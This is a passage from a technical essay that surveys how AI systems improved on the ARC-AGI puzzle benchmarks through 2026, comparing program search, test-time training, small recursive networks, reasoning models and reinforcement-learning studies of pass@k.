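The foundation announced the 2026 results on December 4. According to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private puzzles. Four teams passed 85%, the target for the grand prize. Commercial models had already passed 85%. ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's table of model scores, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-6.2 scored 98.5%.

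Chollet and colleagues wrote in January that engineering was now the main obstacle to a high score. One top-ranked system, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), is consistent with that claim. It uses several agents, which are copies of the open reasoning model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with tools for writing files and running code. Each agent works on the puzzle separately, writing and testing programs in its own workspace. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers.

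Much of the work went into making the model fit. Frieder removed some of its parts, stored the remaining weights at lower precision, and trained a small helper model that speeds up writing by guessing the next tokens. One submission also used weights from further reinforcement learning. The best submission scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

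Nguyen and Trinh used the same model under the same limits and reached 56.67%. Their system let the model test a program on the examples and get the errors back, but at most twice per attempt. Frieder's system seems to search more, with several agents testing programs and a refiner comparing their work. But it also compressed the model to use less memory and used reinforcement learning, so the 30-point difference can't be attributed to search alone.

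### More search or better proposals

A program search can select only from the programs proposed to it. Scores may have risen because search found rules the models would otherwise have missed, or because the models became so good at proposing rules that they need to test only a few.

The number of programs that systems have to test supports the second explanation. In one trial of Nguyen and Trinh's system on 172 test grids from the public puzzles, the checkers accepted the model's first program for 87 grids and its second for another 25. So when the model found a program that fitted all the examples, it usually did so on the first try, whereas a brute-force solver might have had to test millions.

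But the model could reason for up to 80,000 tokens before it submitted that first program, and it may have proposed and rejected many rules along the way. Chollet and colleagues quote reasoning in which models find that a solution breaks one of a puzzle's constraints and set out to search for alternatives. Much of the search may have moved from the surrounding software into the model's reasoning.

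Another of Nguyen and Trinh's experiments suggests that this exploration matters. They trained one copy of Qwen3.8-27B on its own successful reasoning, including its detours. They trained another on a mixture of such reasoning and tidy explanations of the rule, written by a program or a model that already had the answer. With the same limit on reasoning, the first copy solved 37 of 172 test grids and the second solved 9. The second copy began 149 of its 172 attempts with the words "Solution summary", and all 149 failed. Nguyen and Trinh suggest that it had learned to state a rule without exploring. The two sets of training data also differed in size and length, so the evidence is not conclusive.

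Trying more candidates also helps if the system can recognise a good one. The copy trained on its own reasoning solved 62 of the 172 test grids with one long attempt, counting both the programs it wrote and its direct answers. When Nguyen and Trinh pooled between 8 and 22 attempts per grid, at least one attempt was right for 99 grids. The model could therefore produce correct answers for many of the grids it had failed, and a good way of choosing among its answers could have recovered some of them.

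### Gains at equal cost

Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points, but it also raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. The gain therefore doesn't show that checking programs is a better use of computation than longer reasoning. Less than a year later, Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% without a loop, for $0.45 per puzzle. Better training achieved about half of the loop's gain at a lower cost than running Gemini 3 Pro alone.

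The twelve-hour limit allows a fairer comparison, because the time the system spends writing and checking programs leaves less time for other attempts. The table shows three changes that Nguyen and Trinh made under this limit.

| Model and change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B writes a program in a separate request after each answer | 26.81% | 21.39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B writes a program in the same request as the answer | 33.61% | 37.22% |
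| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next sees its program's errors and can revise it | 59.88% | 60.47% |

The first two rows are scores on semi-private puzzles, and the last is from a trial on public ones. Writing the program in a separate request lowered the score because the model had to reread its own long reasoning, which took nearly two of the twelve hours. When the model wrote the program in the same request as its reasoning, the program took only a few per cent of the tokens and the score went up. In the last row, the earlier version normally wrote and checked a program too, so the small difference mainly reflects the value of letting the model see its errors and try again. The revising version was four points ahead halfway through the run, but the earlier version had almost caught up by the end.

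So checking a program against the examples can be worth the time, but it adds a few points if the total time stays fixed. Letting the model write more also raised the score. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next initially used so much memory that it could work on only a few puzzles at a time. Nguyen and Trinh removed the quarter of its specialised components that mattered least. The model was then about as accurate as before and wrote about 50% faster, which left time to answer more of the puzzles.

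The winning score also rose from 24% to 91% without any change in the chips or the time allowed. The systems became much better at using the twelve hours, but they also started from better models. NVARC's model has 4 billion weights, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion, uses about 6 billion of them for each token, and probably took far more computation to train. As with Jones's Hex networks, extra computation during training may have replaced some of the computation needed during the test.

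### Have the puzzles become familiar?

Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still become familiar with the type of puzzle. Chollet and colleagues believe this has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. If the public and secret puzzles are similar enough, a model trained on a lot of public material can do well on the secret ones without being equally good at unfamiliar problems.

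Their evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, but the model's reasoning labelled 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. This strongly suggests that its training data contained a good deal about the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues can't tell whether the developer included this data intentionally, or how much it raised the score.

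Leaked answers could also inflate scores. Some of the semi-private puzzles may have leaked, because they have passed through commercial developers' servers. The private puzzles have not, and Chen's system ran offline. Its score of 91.25% is therefore less likely to reflect leaked answers than the scores of commercial models are, but no less likely to reflect practice on similar puzzles.

Training on puzzles from one source doesn't always improve results on puzzles from another. Nguyen and Trinh trained NVARC's model on 36,000 artificial puzzles from a generator with 72 rule programs. Its accuracy on new puzzles from the same generator rose from 5.8% to 61.7%, but on real ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it went from 9 correct answers out of 47 to 8. By contrast, training on 1,920 real puzzles from the same source as the semi-private test set raised the average score on that set from 28.96% to 31.72%.

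They also tried the reverse, giving 30 artificial puzzles to versions of Qwen3.8-27B trained for ARC-AGI-2. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, these models solved three to five of the puzzles, or 10% to 17%, compared with 30% to 33% of the test grids in the public ARC-AGI-2 set. The artificial puzzles also follow short, exact rules, but their grids are about twice as large and nobody checked whether people can solve them, so they may just be harder. If people found the two sets equally easy, the gap would be good evidence that familiarity accounts for part of the models' ARC-AGI-2 score.

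## Training on the puzzle at test time

Program search usually leaves a model's weights unchanged while the model works on a puzzle. *Test-time training* updates the weights by training the model on the puzzle's examples before it answers, then discards the changes before the next puzzle. Chollet and colleagues credit this method with the top competition scores of 2024 and 2025.

### Turning three examples into 240 exercises

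Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied the method to ARC-AGI-1 with versions of Meta's open language model Llama 3. They first trained the model on artificial puzzles. For each test puzzle, their software then did the following:

1. Take one example, hide its output, and use it as a practice question, with the remaining examples as demonstrations. Repeat for each example.
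2. Make more exercises by rotating or reflecting all the grids in the same way and by swapping colours throughout.
3. Train a small set of extra weights on the exercises.
4. Have the model answer several rotated and reflected versions of the real question.
5. Turn the answers back to the original orientation, take a vote, and submit the top two.

Suppose a puzzle has three examples, A, B and C. Leaving out one at a time gives three exercises: work out C from A and B, B from A and C, and A from B and C. Applying each of a square's eight symmetries (four rotations, counting no rotation, and their mirror images) turns these into 3 × 8 = 24 exercises. Ten ways of reassigning the colours bring the total to 240. Akyürek and colleagues also shuffled the examples and sometimes shifted or enlarged the grids, but used at most 250 exercises per puzzle.

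The exercises still make sense after a rotation because the rule turns with the grids. If the rule is to extend a coloured cell to the right, after a quarter turn clockwise every example shows a cell extending downwards.

The extra weights come from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one of the model's tables of weights, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA keeps W fixed and uses W + BA in its place, where B has 4,096 rows and 128 columns and A has 128 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts only the million or so numbers in A and B, and each puzzle gets its own pair. The whole procedure took about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one Nvidia A100 chip.

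### What each part contributes

Akyürek and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using a model with a billion weights and 80 puzzles.

| Version | Puzzles solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| Practice only on the hidden output, not on the demonstrations' outputs too | 26 |
| One set of extra weights shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Each example as a separate exercise, without demonstrations | 18 |
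| No rotations, reflections or colour changes | 13 |

The paper prints some of these figures with percentage signs, but the losses it reports only add up if they are numbers of puzzles.

A model with 8 billion weights went from 18.3% to 47.1% across all 400 public evaluation puzzles, a gain that includes the effect of voting. With the same method, a model that Li and colleagues had trained to output answer grids directly reached 53.0%. Adding their program search raised the score to 61.9%, slightly above the average person's 60.2%. The combined system scored only 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles, which Akyürek and colleagues think may differ more from the training data.

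They also compared which puzzles the two approaches could solve. Before their version of test-time training, Li and colleagues' direct-answer model solved 42.2% of the puzzles that program search had solved, and afterwards it solved 73.5%. Test-time training therefore let the model solve many more of these puzzles without writing or testing any programs.

Test-time training gave the model no new information about the puzzle, because the examples were already in its prompt, but it did add a lot of computation. As a control, *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion weights on examples in the same format but with wrong outputs. The gain disappeared, and the model scored 2%. So extra training helps only if the examples show the actual rule.

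Much smaller models also improve. In *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, N8python reports that a transformer with 50 million weights solved 9.0% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when it gave one direct answer, and 47.75% with test-time training and 128 transformed versions of each question. The two scores also differ in the number of attempts, so they don't show how much the training alone contributed. On ARC-AGI-2, *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge* (Talley, Adekunle and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model with test-time training scored 21.7% on the evaluation puzzles and 96.1% on the training puzzles.

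The best competition entries added an explicit search for the answer. According to Nguyen and Trinh, a 2024 team called the ARChitects first trained its model on each puzzle's examples. The software then built possible answer grids piece by piece and abandoned any to which the model assigned too low a probability. It ranked the finished grids by the probabilities the model assigned them in several orientations. This system scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and NVARC, the 2025 winner, followed its design. Both systems' scores therefore reflect search as well as test-time training.

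### Starting from random weights

All of these models had already trained on text or many other puzzles. CompressARC, the system in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), does not have that advantage. It starts each puzzle with a new network of 76,000 random weights and trains it only on that puzzle.

CompressARC looks for a short description of the puzzle. If every output fills the row that contains a coloured cell, stating this rule once takes much less space than listing every cell of every output. Liao and Gu let the missing output be anything, because they expect the shortest description of the whole puzzle to fill it in by the same rule as the others.

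The network turns a set of random numbers, z, into a complete set of grids. Training adjusts both the network's weights and the distribution from which z comes, to reduce

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy.

The first term measures how much information about the puzzle z contains. It is zero if z is pure noise and grows as training makes z more specific. The cross-entropy measures how much information it would take to correct the network's predictions for the known grids. Correcting a cell takes 1 bit if the network gives its true colour a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if the probability is 1/8. The missing output adds nothing to L, so the network fills it in using what it has learned from the known grids.

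In one puzzle, light blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and the solver must colour each box according to its position, such as red at the top and blue at the bottom. After 50 training steps, the network was copying the lines. After 150 steps, it gave neighbouring cells similar colours, and after 200, its patches of colour stopped at the lines. By step 350, it was giving the boxes on each side the right colour, though its prediction for the middle one was still uncertain. It had solved the puzzle by step 1,500.

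CompressARC trains for 2,000 steps per puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2. A standard image-processing network, trained on the same examples from each puzzle, solved 0.75% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Sapient, an AI lab in Singapore, published the *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (HRM). Its network has 27 million weights and two modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details. Sapient said the brain inspired this design. The paper reported a score of 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

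HRM trains on the examples of 960 puzzles, including the 400 on which Sapient tested it, but not on the test outputs. When it answers, its only input is the test grid and a label that identifies the puzzle and any rotation, reflection or colour change. It doesn't get the puzzle's examples, so it has to learn during training which rule belongs to each label. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a learned code for this label is the only connection between a puzzle's examples and its test grid. HRM therefore can't attempt a puzzle unless it has trained on that puzzle's examples.

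In August 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the puzzles, tested which parts of HRM mattered. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. Replacing its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five points, so the brain-inspired design wasn't the main reason for HRM's success.

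HRM's repeated revision of its answers mattered more. It feeds its draft answer back into the network for another round, and a second round raised the score by 13 points. Eight rounds doubled the single-round score. Most of this benefit came from training the network with revision. Training with up to 16 rounds raised the score by more than 15 points even when the network answered in one round, and using more rounds to answer added relatively little. As in the chess networks trained on Stockfish's scores, much of the benefit of repeated computation was already in the weights.

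### Smaller and simpler networks

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified HRM to a single two-layer network, the *Tiny Recursive Model* (TRM). It keeps a draft answer, y, and numerical working notes, z. The network updates z six times, then uses the result to update y. It runs this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

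The same design works on other puzzles without training on the test puzzle. After training on a thousand hard Sudoku puzzles, TRM solved 87.4% of 423,000 new ones, compared with 55.0% for HRM. TRM solved 73.7% when it made fewer updates per round. The network revises one draft repeatedly, and the software doesn't check the draft against the rules of Sudoku or compare it with other solutions.

TRM's ARC-AGI score depends on many attempts as well as on revision. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that voting over 1,000 samples raised the accuracy of TRM's first-choice answer by 10.75 percentage points over a single attempt. Giving TRM a blank or random puzzle label reduced its accuracy to zero.

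A plain transformer can do about as well as TRM. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the developer mvakde trained one from random weights in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2 without feeding its drafts back into the network. The developer also objects to describing TRM as having 7 million weights, because the codes for its puzzle labels contain more than 100 million additional weights.

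Like HRM and TRM, mvakde's network trains on the examples of all the test puzzles together. Critics called this training on the test. mvakde replied that the test outputs stay hidden and every solver is supposed to see the examples, but accepted that learning all the puzzles at once may be unrealistic. When mvakde trained the network on each puzzle separately, as CompressARC does, the score fell to 20%.

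This result helps show how much the networks learn from other puzzles. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the 400 evaluation puzzles, the score fell from 41% to 31%, and the foundation concluded that training on other puzzles helps only to a limited extent. But HRM could still use what it learned from one evaluation puzzle to solve another. ARC Prize guessed that training on each puzzle separately would score about the same as CompressARC, which it put at 21%. mvakde's 20% fits this guess, although it comes from a different network. If HRM behaves the same way, about half its score depends on what it learns from other puzzles. These networks reuse very little human text, but they still reuse what they learn from puzzles that people designed around a shared set of basic concepts.

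Several researchers improved on these systems in 2026. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a version of TRM called STRM and reports scores for a related model, URM.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% |
| HRM | 41% | 5% |
| mvakde's transformer | 44% | 7% |
| TRM | 45% | 8% |
| STRM | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| URM | 53.8% | 16.0% |

*ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) treats the puzzles as pictures and trains VARC, an image network with 18 million weights, first on other puzzles and then on each test puzzle. VARC scored 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and a combination of networks scored 60.4%. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) notes that VARC's initial training uses hundreds of thousands of examples from hand-written generators as well as the original puzzles.

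TRM's original training needed far more computation than the competition allows. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, stayed within the limit by training the network on 1,280 public puzzles beforehand, so that it needed only a short period of training on the competition puzzles. Jones measured the same trade-off in Hex, where more computation in advance meant less was needed during the test.

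### Whether training counts as search

Test-time training adjusts a model's weights to make it reproduce the examples. It uses *gradient descent*, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Researchers describe this process both as search and as learning.

Training on the puzzle is arguably a form of search, because each setting of the weights is a candidate, the error on the examples is its score, and each step revises the candidate according to the score. Liao and Gu derived CompressARC from the problem of searching for the shortest program that prints the puzzle. Testing every possible program would have taken far too long, so they used gradient descent to approximate the search. Chollet and colleagues class test-time training as a refinement loop, along with systems that write and revise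 programs. In their view, the trained weights are a program for solving the puzzle.

The argument for calling test-time training learning rather than search is that gradient descent keeps adjusting the same network, whereas program search chooses among rival programs. Chollet and colleagues list "no branching search" among CompressARC's distinctive features. Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, present test-time training as a way for a network to acquire new abstractions while solving a problem. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* also separates test-time learning from test-time search.

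In the puzzle with the coloured boxes, CompressARC's solution depended on four parts of z. In some runs, one of these parts lost its information during training, and the network typically failed to recover the right answer afterwards. A system training several networks could have dropped that one and continued with another, but CompressARC trains only one. mvakde found that several runs together solved 55% of the puzzles, compared with 44% for the reported model, so different runs fail on different puzzles. Getting those extra answers would require a way to choose between the runs, which would be search in the ordinary sense.

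Gradient descent fits the broad definition of search if each version of the network counts as a separate candidate. But ordinary training also uses gradient descent, including the training that gives a language model its knowledge of human text. If gradient descent on three examples is search, then almost everything a network can do comes from search. The claim that new problems need search then becomes very hard to disprove, because any successful learning would confirm it.

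If test-time training is instead a fast form of learning, it is a counterexample to the argument that a failure of reuse shows a need for search. Akyürek and colleagues' model could not solve most of the puzzles with its existing weights, but it solved many more after learning from the examples. On this interpretation, reuse was not enough for that model, and it improved by learning something new rather than by searching.

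Under either interpretation, a model doesn't need to change its weights during the test to do at least as well as NVARC. In Nguyen and Trinh's tests, Qwen3.8-27B scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 by reasoning at length with fixed weights than NVARC did by training on each puzzle. This doesn't show that reasoning is the better method, because the two systems differ greatly in size and earlier training.

The error minimized in test-time training measures only how well the network reproduces grids it has been given. So even if test-time training is search, it isn't outcome search, and a system could adapt to new puzzles this way without planning towards any result in the world.

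### What the method depends on

Test-time training needs examples with correct answers, and many new problems come without any. An unsolved conjecture has no solved versions to train on if they all depend on the same missing idea. In an unfamiliar game, a player may have to discover the goal before it has any correct moves to learn from. Frieder's system for such games keeps its weights fixed and writes what it discovers to files.

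The method also benefits greatly from knowing which changes leave a puzzle essentially the same. Without rotations, reflections and colour changes, Akyürek and colleagues' model solved fewer than half as many puzzles. The researchers already knew about these symmetries and wrote them into the software; the model didn't discover them from the three examples.

CompressARC has even more of this knowledge built in, although it never trains on another puzzle. Rotating the grids or swapping their colours changes its network's output in the same way. The network also has operations for tasks such as shifting a pattern by one cell. Liao and Gu used the public training puzzles to help design these features, and they call the architecture "heavily engineered". The standard image network's very low score suggests that gradient descent achieves little from the same examples without these features. mvakde's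 network also depends on how it represents the grid. Replacing its three-part code for each cell's position with a single running number lowered its score from 44% to 24%.

A network that starts with random weights can still depend on human knowledge. A language model gets this knowledge from text, while CompressARC gets it from the people who designed its network. In both cases, the knowledge narrows the range of rules the system is likely to learn from a few examples.

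Akyürek and colleagues also tried the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, mostly in ordinary language. Rotations and colour changes don't apply to these tasks, so the researchers created extra training data only by shuffling the order of the examples. For each task, the model had ten examples with answers. It scored 40.9% without seeing any of them, 50.5% with all ten in its prompt, and 57.8% after training on them. Training on each question and answer separately, without other examples in the prompt, gave only 51.5%.

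Accuracy rose by at least two percentage points on 12 tasks and fell by at least that much on two others. Some of the largest gains came on tasks with regular patterns, such as closing brackets in the right order and putting adjectives in the usual English order. On true-or-false logical expressions, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that this task depends on working through a sequence of steps, which a few weight updates may not help with.

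On these tasks, sharing one set of extra weights improved the results, whereas on the grid puzzles it made them worse. Akyürek and colleagues point out that the written instructions make the tasks easy to tell apart and that practice on many of the tasks helps with others. For example, practice at ordering five objects also helps with ordering three. These results are weaker evidence about novel problems than the grid puzzle results, because the tasks had been public for years and the model could already do many of them.

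## Reasoning models on unfamiliar problems

Test-time training needs solved examples of the problem, but a reasoning model can start without any, and its weights stay fixed while it works. It adapts to a problem by writing about it, often at length, before it answers. On ARC-AGI-2, this writing raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 1.5% to 42.4%. The writing could help because the model uses it to search, or because it lets the model do more computation.

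### Training on answers that software can check

Reasoning models learn to write this way through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, such as maths questions with a known result or programming tasks with tests. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a checker scores each one 1 if its final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the weights to make successful solutions more likely and failed ones less likely.

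A popular version called GRPO compares each solution's score with the average score for the same problem. Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right, so the average score is 0.25. Each right solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it, and these differences determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each solution. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

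The checker scores only the model's answer, so a method that no person has used gets the same reward as one from a textbook. Training is itself a search whose results are stored in the weights, which makes it amortised search, as in AlphaGo Zero.

Suppose a reasoning model has to find two whole numbers that add up to 20 and multiply to 91. It might try 10 and 10, then 9 and 11, then 8 and 12, whose products are 100, 99 and 96, before reaching 7 and 13, whose product is 91. This is a search over hypotheses, because the model proposes pairs and rejects those that fail. But the model could also use a procedure from school algebra that never considers a wrong pair. It would halve 20 to get 10, subtract 91 from 10² to get 9, take the square root to get 3, and answer 10 − 3 and 10 + 3. A long piece of written reasoning can mix the two methods, and its length doesn't show how much of it is search.

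### The o3 result of December 2024

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) described ARC-AGI-1 as "unbeaten" as of December 5, 2024, when the best score on the private puzzles was 55.5%. Fifteen days later, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reported the scores of a preview version of o3. GPT-4o had scored 5%.

| | 6 attempts per puzzle | 1,024 attempts per puzzle |
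|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens per semi-private puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per semi-private puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

On the semi-private puzzles, both settings used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the more expensive setting made more attempts rather than longer ones. The test accepts at most two answers per puzzle, so some method had to choose among the 1,024 attempts, and the extra 12 points therefore came from search in the ordinary sense. But o3 had already scored 75.7% with six attempts, and choosing among so few attempts can't explain most of its lead over GPT-4o.

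Some of that lead may come from practice, since OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released publicly in April 2025 was a different version.

Chollet's explanation in the announcement treats an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human text. A prompt retrieves one of them and the model applies it. In his account, this works for familiar tasks, but a new task requires combining several programs into a new one. He speculated that o3 does this by searching through possible chains of thought, each of which is a program written in ordinary language. A second model presumably scores them, perhaps in a way similar to AlphaZero's tree search.

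He also pointed out two weaknesses that such a search would have. Running Python code shows whether it reproduces a puzzle's examples, but a program in ordinary language needs a model to evaluate it, and the model may be wrong on unfamiliar problems. The second weakness, he believed, was that o3 depended on reasoning that human experts had written and labelled, whereas AlphaZero learned from its own games.

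OpenAI describes its reasoning models more simply. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that models such as GPT-5 Thinking generate an explicit chain of thought before answering. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalls that a research project in mid-2023 made the company confident it could scale up the training of such models, which he describes as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". Neither description mentions a tree search or a second model that scores the candidates. Pachocki's phrase also fits poorly with the idea that human experts had to supply the reasoning. However, neither account explains how OpenAI ran o3 on these puzzles.

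Qwen3.8-27B, a later model, scored 42.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 without any surrounding search software, so tree search seems unnecessary, whether or not o3 used it. If Chollet is right that new puzzles require a search through programs, a model can run that search within its own reasoning.

### One model at several reasoning settings

Developers often let users choose how much a model reasons. Comparing one model at different settings is similar to comparing a Go program with and without search, because the model is normally the same at every setting. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists the scores of a Chinese model from July 2026 on the semi-private puzzles.

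| Reasoning setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| High | 87.0% | 56.0% |
| Max | 89.0% | 61.4% |

More reasoning helped more on the harder puzzles, where the score rose by 15.4 points, compared with 5 on ARC-AGI-1. The step from High to Max added less than the step from Low to High. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, gains typically level off as reasoning time grows. However, Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving well past the largest amount of computation they used on any one task in training. A model that had only memorised reasoning of a certain length would not be expected to improve in this way.

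At its highest setting, DeepSeek's model cost two cents per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and scored slightly higher than o3 had nineteen months earlier at $4,560 per puzzle. A better-trained model evidently did not need most of the candidates o3 generated at its expensive setting, although DeepSeek's model may also have had more practice on similar puzzles.

Unlike the Go comparison, comparing longer answers with shorter ones changes several things at once. A longer answer has room for more calculation, more checking and more alternative ideas, and the scores don't show which of these helped. Chance also affects the scores. DeepSeek's model solved at least three public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at the High setting that it failed at Max.

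### Pass@k and what training adds

Because answers vary by chance, researchers often measure *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt usually seems unable to solve it. But the chance that all 256 attempts fail is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%, so pass@256 is about 92%. A search that generated 256 candidates and could perfectly recognise a correct one would have the same success rate.

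Yue and colleagues used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. These made-up figures for a two-problem test show how pass@k can distinguish between these effects.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

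The training looks very successful if the model gets one attempt. With 256 attempts, the untrained model solves more problems than the trained one, because training has removed the model's small chance of solving problem B.

Yue and colleagues found roughly this when they tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the practice problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

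A model given many attempts also has many chances to guess a number correctly. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest questions that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The original model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 questions it solved, and the trained model on 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the original model's success on these questions. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a program has to pass every test, which is almost impossible by guessing.

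They also measured how well the original model predicted the trained model's solutions, using *perplexity*. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent, on average, to choosing each token from two equally likely options. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the original model, so the original model was already likely to write solutions like them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

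If they are right, reinforcement learning mainly removes the need for a later search. Before training, someone could find the solution by drawing many samples and checking them. After training, the model usually writes it on the first attempt. This matters most when there is no way to check answers, because one right answer among 255 wrong ones is then of little use.

Yue and colleagues also tested a small model that had learned from solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, a process called *distillation*. It beat the original model at every k they tried. In these experiments, reusing another system's solutions widened the range of problems the model could solve, while searching through its own attempts with reinforcement learning narrowed it.

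The result depends on how many attempts count as a fair test. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce the right solution, so they limited each model to a practical number of attempts. They tested only models with up to 32 billion weights and left open whether much more training would change the outcome. They suggest that better ways of exploring, or training in which the model interacts with an environment over many turns, might add new abilities.

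### Problems the original model never solved

Other researchers responded with problems that the original model rarely or never solved. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *RL Grokking Recipe* that a project called ProRL extended what a model could do on puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions, where the original model had performed poorly. They thought it was hard to tell where the improvements in such projects came from, because the models were trained on large mixed collections of problems. They built their own collection, DELTA, from families of problems that software can generate in any number.

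One family comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colours on a tape. Sun and colleagues invented a written language for the factories and new puzzles to go with it, so a model couldn't have seen either in training. In one set of puzzles, the factory has to accept any tape that contains a particular sequence of colours.

The original model, with 4 billion weights, solved none of these 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. That is 12,800 failures, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below about 1 in 4,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because there were no right answers to reward.

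Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit, so that a factory that passed seven of ten tests earned 0.7. The model's reward rose for about 100 training steps and then leveled off, with complete solutions still extremely rare. But when they used partial credit as a warm-up and then rewarded only complete solutions, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, and then its score rose suddenly to nearly 100%. It eventually solved the entire test set.

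At the default settings, each step used 48 puzzles and 16 attempts at each, so the model made about 346,000 attempts during those 450 steps. This was a very large search, guided at first by a finer measure of success that people had designed. The result shows that reinforcement learning can produce a skill that the original model almost never displayed. But the model practised on 742 puzzles from the same family as the test puzzles, so the result doesn't show that a model can solve a single unfamiliar problem on first sight.

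The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Sun and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing skills on easier problems or with weaker training methods. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) directly answers the question in Yue and colleagues' title. A curriculum presents problems in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. Like partial credit, this can give the model some early successes.

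A skill learned this way might still work only on problems similar to those used in practice. OMEGA, an earlier collection of 40 families of maths problems, separates three degrees of novelty: harder cases of a familiar kind, new combinations of familiar skills, and problems that require a new strategy. DELTA uses the same three degrees for programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a box.

| Degree of novelty | Practice problems | Test problems | Result in DELTA |
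|---|---|---|---|
| Harder cases | Few collisions | Smaller box, frequent collisions | Improved |
| New combinations | Rotating boxes and rotating objects, separately | Both rotating together | Improved |
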